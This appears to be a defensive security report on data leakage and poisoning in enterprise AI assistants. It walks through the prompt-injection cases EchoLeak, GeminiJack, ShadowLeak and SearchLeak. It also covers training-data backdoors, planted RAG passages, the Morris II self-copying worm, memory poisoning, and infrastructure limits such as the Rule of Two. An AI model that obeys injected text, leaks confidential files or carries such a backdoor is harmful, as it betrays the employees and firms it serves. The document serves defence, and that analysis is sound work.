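Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe a flaw that an attacker could exploit over a network with no privileges and no user interaction. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click a link or open an attachment, but she still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. That condition is easily met in an office where people use Copilot every day.

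According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and Ravia knew of none. Microsoft was better able than its customers to detect exploitation, because the data would have left through a Microsoft service, but there is no independent confirmation of its report.

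Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a prompt injection that steals data from a production system, but nobody is known to have used it against a victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of such an attack being "weaponized", though "demonstrated" would be a better word. Their claim that it was the first is also narrow, since Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Ravia points out that the earlier attacks generally needed the user to do something specific or limited what an attacker could take. EchoLeak removed both restrictions in a product that already had several defences against this kind of attack, which makes it important evidence even without a victim.

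Ravia also writes that, to his knowledge, no admin setting could have prevented the attack. This is probably right about the attack as a whole, but a working rule that kept labelled files away from Copilot would have reduced what the attack could reach, because the model can't leak a file that never enters its context. Aim sells a guardrail against scope violations, so it had a reason to stress the limits of what customers could do themselves.

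#### Similar flaws in other products

GeminiJack, a proof-of-concept attack, worked in much the same way against Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker put hostile text in a shared document or calendar entry, an employee's search retrieved it, and the assistant sent data to outside infrastructure. Google responded by separating its Vertex AI Search product from Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Separating the two products is a more structural change than closing a gap in a link filter, but how much it helps depends on whether outside text and confidential files can still end up in the same prompt.

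In a third case, ShadowLeak, the firm's own monitoring could have missed the theft. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent ran on the provider's servers and sent the request carrying the data from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that such a request might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the company's computers. DLP software on an employee's laptop can't inspect data that never passes through the laptop. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

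Copilot had a similar flaw a year after EchoLeak. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports that it could have allowed data theft with a single click. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, describes what appears to be the same flaw and adds that it exposed authentication codes as well as files. Okemwa's headline uses the word "attackers", but security researchers found the flaw. Microsoft's repairs in 2025 evidently did not fix the underlying problem, which is that Copilot reads private data and outside text together.

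### A leak with no hostile prompt

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled "Confidential", even though some organisations had set a DLP policy to keep Copilot from processing emails and files with that label. No attack was involved. Ordinary DLP inspects data as it leaves the organisation, whereas this kind is meant to act before the assistant uses the content.

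Microsoft confirmed the fault and, in service advisory CW1226324, blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not seem to be affected. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson gave a similar account and said the company had deployed a configuration update worldwide. The fix was rolling out by 10 February.

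The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros also tested the policy with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. His organisation had already received the fix, so the test shows how the policy should work but doesn't reproduce the fault. Customers' reports and Microsoft's own admission are enough to establish that the fault existed. Its scale is unknown. TechInformed found that public copies of the advisory did not give the number of organisations or emails affected, or the date the defect first appeared.

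The direct harm was probably small. Microsoft said Copilot gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. A notice about the fault also appeared on an NHS England support dashboard, but NHS England told the BBC that no patient data was exposed and that only the people who had written the processed emails could see them (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*). Microsoft's claim that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" is only half convincing, though. The access controls did hold, but the software failed to apply the existing DLP policy in two folders, so the policy gave no protection there.

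Prompt controls could not have prevented this. The employee made an honest request, the model did exactly what she asked, and no outsider had written anything hostile for an injection filter to block. The error was in the code that determined what the model was allowed to receive.

The two kinds of failure can make each other worse, though. Keeping confidential mail out of Copilot limits the damage a hostile email can do if it gets through. While the fault was active, a confidential draft could enter the same context as a stranger's instructions. Nobody has reported an attack that used this, but the firm would have been relying on a safeguard that wasn't working.

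Microsoft's rules also vary by product. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content that a label excludes from Copilot in specific Office apps remains available in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested a label in Word could easily assume that it worked everywhere. A sensible test is to put a harmless labelled document in each place the assistant can search, then ask for it through each product the firm uses. The test should include Sent Items, since confidential emails end up there.

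### When employees give the data away

Employees can also send confidential data out themselves. A payroll clerk who pastes a salary table into an outside chatbot is allowed to open the table, so the access check succeeds. The copied text doesn't carry the table's label. DLP in the browser may detect the salaries, but not if the clerk uses a personal phone. Once the provider has the text, the firm's retention rules no longer determine when it is deleted.

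Data can leak even when the company assistant hasn't been misled and the outside service is working properly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 entry on sensitive information disclosure includes data that users enter by accident and that the system later exposes to other users. Entering some data is itself a breach. If a contract forbids sharing its terms with third parties, pasting it into an unapproved service breaks the contract even if nobody ever sees it again.

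It is hard to tell how often employees do this. The best recent figure from outside the security industry measures only use of generative AI, and comes from a 2025 survey by NASCIO, an association of US state technology chiefs. Of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82 per cent (about 42) reported that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. An office with a few users counts the same as one with thousands. Help Net Security, which reports the survey, presents this growth as wider exposure to prompt injection. The growth also gives employees more chances to disclose data, but the survey doesn't show how many of their prompts contain anything confidential.

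Security vendors publish figures that are closer to the question because their software inspects what employees send. One vendor, Netskope, reports that almost a third of workers use AI covertly at work and that this has caused a surge in data policy violations, according to ITPro. Netskope profits from concern about the problem, and its customers may not be typical. The number of violations also depends on each firm's policy. A firm that bans all outside chatbots will record a violation when an employee asks one for a synonym, while a permissive firm may record nothing when someone uploads a customer list. An independent study would need a sample of real prompts and people to judge which ones contained confidential data, and collecting those prompts would itself create a privacy risk.

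An approved AI service, with a contract that limits what the provider may keep, will often prevent more disclosure than a ban on outside AI tools, because employees who want help with a table have a permitted place to get it. A ban is easy to enforce on devices the firm manages but much harder on phones it doesn't manage.

### Hidden context exposure

The prompt can contain information that the firm wants to keep private. OWASP's 2026 category of hidden context exposure covers everything the application adds to the prompt but doesn't intend users to see, whereas its predecessor covered only the system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* lists developer instructions, retrieved policy documents and tool descriptions as examples. An attacker may extract this text directly or infer its content from the model's behaviour.

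How serious a prompt leak is depends on what the prompt contains. If an attacker learns that the company assistant must be polite and answer in British English, little harm is done. A list of the assistant's tools and their parameters would help the attacker plan a better injection. A leaked password would be far worse, because the attacker could use it without going through the assistant.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt. OWASP warns that attackers could use this knowledge to get around the limit, but this would work only if the model enforces it. If the bank's payment software rejects anything over $5,000, the attacker has learned only the limit, which may well be public already. OWASP also argues in the entry that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk, and that the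 bank's mistake would be to leave authorisation to a model.

Tests support OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover a system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is a capture-the-flag study, in which attackers hunt for a planted secret. Its main result, the figure in the title, is therefore not the share of real applications that leak. But it agrees with the earlier experiment on planted secrets, in which default safety settings failed in all three models.

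SecureFlag, which sells security training, goes further and advises developers to treat nothing in the hidden context as secret. This works for instructions and tool descriptions, but not for retrieved documents, which the wider definition now includes. The company assistant is useful because it can read confidential contracts, and they have to be in its prompt for it to read them. The firm therefore has to consider who might see these documents. An outsider who extracts a contract by email gains access to confidential information, while an employee who is already allowed to open it gains nothing.

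System prompts are also easy for data governance to overlook. A contract has an owner, a label and perhaps a deletion date, but a system prompt is usually configuration, and a developer may paste in the highest price the firm will pay for steel without thinking of the prompt as a confidential record. Moving the price to a database with its own permissions solves part of the problem, because the assistant then fetches it only for employees who are allowed to see it.

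A statistical check supports the low place of hidden context exposure in OWASP's ranking. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combined the experts' vote with incident data to calculate a range of plausible positions for each risk. Hidden context exposure had a less than 5 per cent chance of ranking in the top five, whereas sensitive information disclosure had a 95 per cent chance of ranking in the top three. The two categories overlap, however, because a leaked prompt that contains customer data could count as either.

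### Checking permissions at retrieval

An assistant that uses RAG often searches an index, a copy of the firm's documents cut into passages. The program that builds the index may need permission to read everything. If the assistant searches the index without checking the employee's rights, any employee can receive passages from any file. The firm can prevent this by storing each document's access list with its passages and comparing it with the employee's rights at the time of each search.

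The index's access lists can become outdated when permissions change between updates. If an employee leaves the merger team on Monday and the index updates its access lists on Friday, she can still get merger documents through the assistant for four days. Checking permissions in the original file system at each search prevents this but makes searches slower.

Retrieval checks of this kind keep employees from reading one another's files. They would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read everything Copilot fetched. To stop such an attack, the check also has to account for whose text is already in the prompt. Reddy and Gujral propose provenance-based access control as one remedy, and Ravia argues that an external email should not be able to relate to internal data.

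Taken literally, Ravia's rule would limit the assistant to files that everyone who has contributed to the prompt may read:

files available = files the employee may read ∩ files the sender may read

If the employee may read 40,000 files and the supplier none, the assistant can read none while the supplier's email is in its context. This would have stopped EchoLeak. It would also stop the assistant from answering the supplier's question about delivery dates, because the delivery schedule is an internal file. The firm could make an exception for the schedule and keep the contracts closed. For each exception, the firm decides whether to expose a known, limited amount of data to get a task done, which is much easier than deciding whether a particular email looks hostile.

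Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model not to obey it, and say that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. The experiments on role confusion showed that tags do not provide a hard separation. A rule in the retrieval software provides one because the software enforces it regardless of what the model outputs.

### Labels that follow the text

Another approach lets the assistant read the contract but controls where its answer can go. The application records which documents entered the prompt and gives the answer the strictest label among them. If one source was "Confidential", so is the answer, and DLP software can block it from leaving the firm. Rewording the text doesn't change the label, which depends only on the sources.

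This deals directly with the weakness of pattern matching, but it can label too many answers confidential. The application usually can't determine which sources influenced an answer, so it has to treat all of them as if they did. If 5 per cent of the passages in the index are confidential and each search draws n passages independently, the share of answers labelled confidential would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

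| Passages in the prompt | Answers labelled "Confidential" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

With twenty passages per answer, nearly two-thirds of answers would be labelled confidential, although only 5% of all passages are. Employees would soon get used to removing the label, and then it would protect very little. The figures would differ in practice because real searches bring up related documents together, but the tendency is the same. Fetching fewer passages helps, as does keeping confidential documents in a separate index that the assistant searches only when a task needs them.

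Labels also have to be enforced on every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left in an image URL, so a data loss prevention (DLP) check on outgoing mail would have missed it, whatever its label. Blocking the connection itself is part of infrastructure security.

Many sensitive files have no label. If employees have labelled 90 per cent of the firm's confidential files, a rule that relies on labels will miss the other tenth even if it works perfectly. Microsoft plans a control that would keep files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI tools, if software has already classified them as sensitive, even without a label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date for both the preview and the general release. This should close part of the gap, though automatic classification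 will miss some documents and wrongly exclude others. Wrong exclusions are less annoying if people can find out what happened. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, describes a change that lets firms add a link to their compliance rules when DLP blocks Copilot from using something.

### Giving the assistant less to read

The simplest of these remedies is to reduce what the assistant can reach. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends that every organisation with Copilot use it alongside the DLP policy. Using both would have limited the exposure of files when the policy failed, but it would not have protected the emails in Sent Items.

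If a site is removed from the assistant's search, the assistant can't leak its contents, so this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack or tracking text after it has been rewritten. But a smaller collection also produces worse answers, and the employee may not know that anything is missing. If an amendment to a contract has been removed, for example, the assistant may give the old price as if it were current. Firms should therefore start by removing material the assistant doesn't need, such as personnel files in a purchasing tool, rather than whatever is most secret.

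Data minimisation also applies to conversations. EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the same chat, so an employee who used one chat for salaries and then supplier mail risked leaking more than one who started a new chat for the mail. *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (OWASP, 2026) treats prompts, outputs and training sets as data to protect. If a retention rule deletes a contract after seven years but leaves its summary in a chat history or saved memory, some of the contract's content remains.

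Short retention also makes leaks harder to investigate. Investigators need old prompts to find out which email misled the assistant and what data the assistant disclosed. A firm that deletes chats every night may never be able to tell customers whether their data was leaked. A restricted log that the assistant can't search preserves this evidence without letting an attacker reach it through the assistant.

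## How can stored data become hostile instructions?

Text from a data store the firm regards as its own can enter a prompt long after somebody wrote it. A supplier's brochure could sit in the company assistant's file index for a year before an employee's question about payment terms causes the assistant to retrieve it. Darapaneni and colleagues list seven states information passes through in an AI system, from collected to remembered and acted upon, and argue that classical data governance covers only the first.

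Poisoning means planting text in data that a system will later learn from or read. Poisoned training data changes the model, so it can affect everyone who uses that model. A planted document changes only the prompts that include it. A corrupted memory changes a user's later sessions, even if nobody opens the original document again.

| Stage | Who can write to it | How long a planted text lasts | Does a check on the user's message see it? |
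|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can publish on pages the developer gathers | Until someone filters it out | No |
| Training | The developer, using the collected text | As long as the model is in use, though more training may weaken the effect | No |
| Fine-tuning | Staff and contractors who supply examples, and sometimes users who rate answers | The same | No |
| Indexing | Employees who save files, and outsiders whose files they save | Until someone removes its passages from the index | No |
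| Retrieval | Nobody directly, but an attacker can word a text so that the search picks it | The rest of that conversation | Only if the check also covers retrieved text |
| Memory | The assistant, influenced by anything it reads | Until someone deletes the note and any copies | No |
| Deletion | Whoever runs the deletion | Copies in indexes, notes and trained models can outlast the file | No |

### Poisoned training data

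A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. If a user types the trigger, a check on the message will scan it, but the trigger may be a harmless-looking phrase that developers have no reason to block unless they know about the backdoor.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a backdoor. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model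 that wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. An attacker could easily write 250 web pages, but developers filter the data they collect, so some pages might never reach the model.

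The study doesn't show that every harmful behaviour is this easy to implant. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Anthropic itself says the results cover simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. To steal a contract, a model would have to recognise the right situation and carry out several steps, and Souly and colleagues left open whether implanting such behaviour takes more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they implanted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

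They did implant a more dangerous behaviour through fine-tuning, teaching Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But this attacker has to get examples into the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing on the web. They could do so through contractors who write examples. Users can also submit misleading ratings to a service that retrains its model on feedback, as An, Kutt and colleagues describe in *GenAI Security Technical Blog Series 3/6*.

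*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one backdoor design survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another left a much weaker backdoor. However, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. That would be a lot of text, but an attacker may be able to plant it. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27 per cent of a commonly used training set.

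Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and their average benchmark scores before post-training were within one point of the clean models'. A firm that rents a model can't inspect the training data either, but it can record which base model each of its systems uses. An and colleagues point out that fine-tuned versions may inherit a backdoor from their base model.

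### Planted documents

An attacker can poison a RAG system just by getting a document into the store it searches. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that the realistic attacker controls a single text, such as a paragraph on a public page or one entry in an internal knowledge base.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of such texts. They assumed that the attacker knows the question in advance and can add passages that argue for a false answer. The system put the five best-matching passages into the prompt of Llama 3 8B, a small model. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a public question set, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 responses with no poisoning, 60 with one planted passage per question and 96 with five. In each of those 96 cases, one of the five planted passages was enough to produce the answer by itself.

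These counts include responses that mentioned the false answer only to reject it. An LLM judge reassessed the 60 responses along with the other 40, classified 35 as endorsing the false answer, and was uncertain about 9. The attack was therefore less successful than the usual measure suggests, but it is still a serious problem for a firm that relies on the answers.

The planted passages contained false evidence, which can do harm without giving the model any instructions. A classifier looking for hostile instructions could therefore easily miss them.

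Dahal and Xiong also found that defences could backfire. When they told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements of the false answer rose from 35 to 61. An adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and compares them with the model's existing knowledge, cut endorsements to 11. But it may have made ordinary answers less useful, since the judge couldn't determine whether 147 of its 200 answers to clean questions were correct.

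Two detectors that looked for unusual search scores caught 59 of the 60 poisoned responses at the lower level of poisoning and none of the 96 at the higher level. A planted passage probably stands out among four genuine ones, but not when every passage in the list is planted.

Results from other systems vary widely. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that the search always returned a single planted passage, but that the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only 11 to 16 per cent of answers. The correct value went missing from 34 to 40 per cent of answers, so the attack did more damage than its success rate suggests. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6 per cent of the store, which implies about sixty rules, and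 about 85 per cent of prompts retrieved planted text. A small, specialised index may therefore be more exposed to a single bad document than a large one.

Laboratory results can also overstate the risk, because many attacks assume that a system indexes documents word for word. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only when documents skipped the usual processing, for example because they were short. It then presents a method for generating planted text meant to survive this processing, so a firm's indexing software may not stop an attack.

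Removing a planted document usually removes its effect. Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages from the prompt and reran the questions. On their second question set, at the higher poisoning level, 87 of the 90 false answers that the attack had introduced disappeared.

Deletion is harder if the text copies itself. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such self-copying text with Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. Their hostile email entered the store of an AI email assistant, which later retrieved it while drafting a reply and copied the hostile text into that reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the text too. The researchers ran the worm only in a test environment, but it showed that deleting the text from one mailbox may leave copies in others.

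### Corrupted memories

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a note can get into an assistant's memory. Someone may write text telling the assistant to save the note, or the system prompt may tell the assistant to save whatever seems relevant. The software may also compress a long conversation into a summary, or the agent may turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. An attacker needs an explicit command only for the first. A false statement that seems useful can get in through the other three, and repeating it makes it more likely to be kept in a summary.

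Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the attack from start to finish in *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker controlled only a document or web page that the user gave to the assistant, and used it to plant a false note about the user in the assistant's memory, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a particular address. The attacker could not read or edit the memory directly and took no part in later conversations.

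When the planted note was meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 per cent. The models differed much less once the note was saved. In later tasks on a related topic, the system retrieved it more than 90 per cent of the time for both models, and the retrieved note affected GPT-5.5's actions in 79 per cent of cases and Sonnet's in 60 per cent. Sonnet's advantage therefore came mostly from rarely saving the note, which is a good reason to place controls at the step where notes are saved. The software around the model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted notes when the researchers gave it a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

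Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in no more than 5 per cent of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also reproduced 24 of 25 attacks on ChatGPT's public website and the same number on Claude's. They had chosen these from attacks that had already worked, so this success rate is not typical. Newer models may also be less vulnerable, given how much resistance to injection improved during 2026.

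#### How long does a bad note last?

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that an earlier memory attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would prevent it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a text just once, in the result of a tool call during the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. The planted text changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15 to 46 per cent of runs, and in 30 to 71 per cent after they optimised its wording for each system.

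Some runs lasted up to 60 sessions. In four of the memory systems the effect weakened over time, but in Letta, which keeps a core set of notes in every prompt, it still appeared in about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the effect disappeared in Letta but still appeared at least once in 45 per cent of runs in Memora, another of the systems. A memory that already holds many ordinary conversations therefore offers some protection, but not enough to rely on.

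An agent that acted on a bad note could also copy the attacker's instruction into its saved record of what it had done. With optimised wording, 37 to 63 per cent of the sessions that retrieved the planted text retrieved at least one of these later copies. Deleting only the original note would have left the copies in place.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature can show where a stored file came from. The signer's software computes a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses a private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file.

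Suppose a supplier signs its brochure, and the indexing software for a company's AI assistant verifies the signature. The company then knows that nobody changed the brochure after it was signed. But an attacker inside the supplier's network might have added hidden text before the signing, an employee might have copied a false paragraph from a website, or the supplier might have written the text to make the assistant describe a bad offer favourably. The signature is valid in all three cases because verification checks only that the supplier's key signed this exact file, not how the text will affect a model.

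Similarly, a model's signature can show which developer released it, but not whether its training data included 250 poisoned documents.

Signatures are still useful if the firm also sets rules about what each signer has authority over. The assistant could accept the supplier's signed brochure as a source for the supplier's own delivery times, but not for the firm's payment rules. The indexing software also has to check the signature before it cuts the file into passages, because the signature can only be verified against the whole file.

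### Protecting the company assistant's file index

Suppose any employee can add to the index by saving an attachment in a shared folder. Anyone who can persuade an employee to save a file can then, in effect, write to the index. The firm should restrict **write permissions** so that outsiders' documents go into a separate part of the index and only the finance team can add payment rules. The assistant should take bank details from the finance database, never from a retrieved document.

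Limiting how many passages one outside source can contribute to a prompt would also help. A single planted passage could still work, but the limit would keep one source from filling the whole list, which is when Dahal and Xiong's detectors failed. An attacker could get around the limit by using several senders.

The firm also needs **provenance records**, which show where each passage came from. For each passage, the index should store the original author, the employee who added the file, the date and the file's hash. Notes in the assistant's memory need a similar record, listing everything that was in the prompt when the assistant wrote them. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism for this in current agents, so the firm may have to build one. If a stranger's email was in the prompt, the software should treat the note as outside text, even though the assistant wrote it.

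**Quarantine** keeps a new document out of general search until someone has checked it. An employee who needs a contract amendment today could still attach it to one conversation. The delay is only useful if the firm uses it for checks such as scanning for hidden text and comparing new figures with those in existing files. If 30 outside documents arrive each working day and a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes five hours a week. That is manageable, but the reviewer may miss a false price in a document that otherwise looks normal.

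**Expiry** removes text that nobody has renewed. The firm might drop brochures after a year and memory notes after a month, while keeping contracts for as long as they are in force. This limits how long an undetected hostile text can do harm, but the assistant will lose useful preferences along with false ones.

**Rollback** means restoring the index to an earlier state. Suppose a hostile brochure enters on 3 March and someone discovers it on 24 March. Restoring the copy from 2 March would remove the brochure, but also three weeks of legitimate documents. With good provenance records, staff can instead delete the brochure's passages and search for every note or saved answer that lists it as a source. They have to repeat the search for anything that drew on those notes, because of the copying that Yang and colleagues observed. Restoring the index won't reverse actions the assistant has already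 taken, such as sending a contract to a stranger or preparing a payment to the wrong account.

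## What can infrastructure prevent once a model has been misled?

Even after a firm deletes a poisoned note, it can't recall a contract that its assistant has already sent to a stranger, so it needs limits on what the assistant can do while someone is misleading it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers will eventually fool the model. The limits therefore have to come from the accounts, servers and network connections around the model.

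### Six limits on the company assistant

| Control | How it works | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The assistant has only the tools and files its tasks need | A hostile email can't make it open payroll files | It can still misuse purchasing files |
| Short-lived credentials | The digital key it uses for a service expires within minutes | A thief can't use a stolen key the next day | The misled assistant can use the key while it is valid |
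| Sandbox | Code runs in an environment cut off from the firm's other systems | Code from a hostile attachment can't delete files on the firm's servers | The code can still damage or leak whatever is inside the sandbox |
| Outbound limits | The network allows connections only to approved addresses | A contract can't leave in a request to an unknown website | It can leave by an approved route, such as email |
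| Quotas | Software caps the number of actions or the amount spent | The assistant can't send 5,000 fraudulent emails overnight | One email is enough to leak a contract |
| Human approval | A person confirms an action before it happens | The employee can stop a contract from going to a stranger | The employee may approve it without reading it |

None of the six controls can stop a false summary. Suppose a supplier's brochure misleads the assistant into describing a bad offer as the cheapest. The assistant has only opened a file it is allowed to read and answered the employee who asked, so there is nothing for a permission or network rule to block. The employee could catch the error by checking the price in the original offer, but she may not, since she asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

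OWASP advises applying least privilege by giving an agent fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and fewer permissions. The firm could remove the company assistant's web browser, give it a mail tool that can reply but not forward or delete, and let it open only the purchasing folders. The assistant also needs an account with narrower rights than the employee's, because an agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges, as McKerchar of the security company Sophos points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

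The software behind each tool has to enforce these permissions, just as a bank shouldn't rely on its chatbot to enforce a transaction limit. Red Hat's *AI security* warns that other safeguards become brittle if the model holds broad, always-on credentials.

An assistant restricted to a few permitted actions can still combine them to do something forbidden. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can only search for files and move them. A hostile file could get it to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. The operator could prevent this by limiting where the assistant can move files as well as which commands it can use.

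Outbound limits have a similar gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The firm therefore needs a list of approved recipients as well as approved sites, and the recipient list is harder to maintain because a purchasing department regularly writes to new people. Approved sites can also pass data on, as one of Microsoft's own services did in EchoLeak.

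Quotas mainly limit cost and scale. Suppose each model call costs 5 pence and a hostile email sends the assistant into a loop that makes a call every two seconds from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday. At 1,800 calls an hour for 62 hours, that is 111,600 calls, or £5,580. A cap of £40 a day would limit the loss to £160 over the four calendar days. The cap should apply to each employee's assistant separately, because otherwise one hostile email could use up the whole firm's allowance.

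### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for whether an agent may work unsupervised. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state, for example by deleting a file, or communicates externally.

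If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the firm must validate them in another reliable way. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful changes that expose no data, such as deleting an order.

The company assistant has all three properties when it reads a supplier's email, searches the firm's files and sends a reply, so the rule forbids it from doing this on its own. Meta describes a way to remove each property from its main example, an email assistant with nearly the same design.

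If the company assistant read mail only from trusted senders, most hostile text would never reach it. But most of a purchasing department's mail comes from outside the company, and an attacker can take over a trusted supplier's mailbox. Without access to internal files, the assistant could answer questions about opening hours but not about an order. The most practical choice is to restrict outward actions, either by having an employee send the assistant's drafts or by letting it send mail unsupervised only to trusted recipients.

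An agent can also switch combinations during a session. It could browse suppliers' websites while it has no private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the firm's files. Text from those websites would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The rule is easy to remember and to check at the design stage, but a firm can easily miscount the properties. A chat window that loads images can communicate externally even if the agent has no mail tool. Memory causes a subtler error, because Meta counts properties within a session and treats a fresh context window as a new session. If the assistant saved a note from a hostile email on Monday, that note is still untrusted input on Tuesday, even if the assistant reads no outside mail that day. Meta's suggestion of filtering data by who wrote it would help only if the memory system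 had recorded where the note came from.

Combinations that the rule permits can also do harm. An agent with no private data could still send fraudulent offers in the firm's name, and one that can't send anything could still mislead the employee. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or misinformation in the agent's answers, and treats misinformation as one of the less serious results of injection. That assessment is too optimistic for a purchasing department, where a false comparison of two bids could easily cost more than a leaked price list.

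### What approval can and can't catch

The Rule of Two often leaves a firm relying on a person to approve actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well, because the employee asked for the message and is willing to look at it. Reviewing is easy on a desktop but much harder through a voice assistant. They also warn against exempting internal mail from approval. Data would still stay inside the firm, but a hostile supplier could have the assistant write to a colleague asking her to approve a payment.

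Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, in which users approve actions without reading them. A filter's false alarms encourage the same habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list tired or overloaded reviewers as a safety risk in their own right, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Neither measures how often this happens, so the size of the effect in AI assistants is uncertain.

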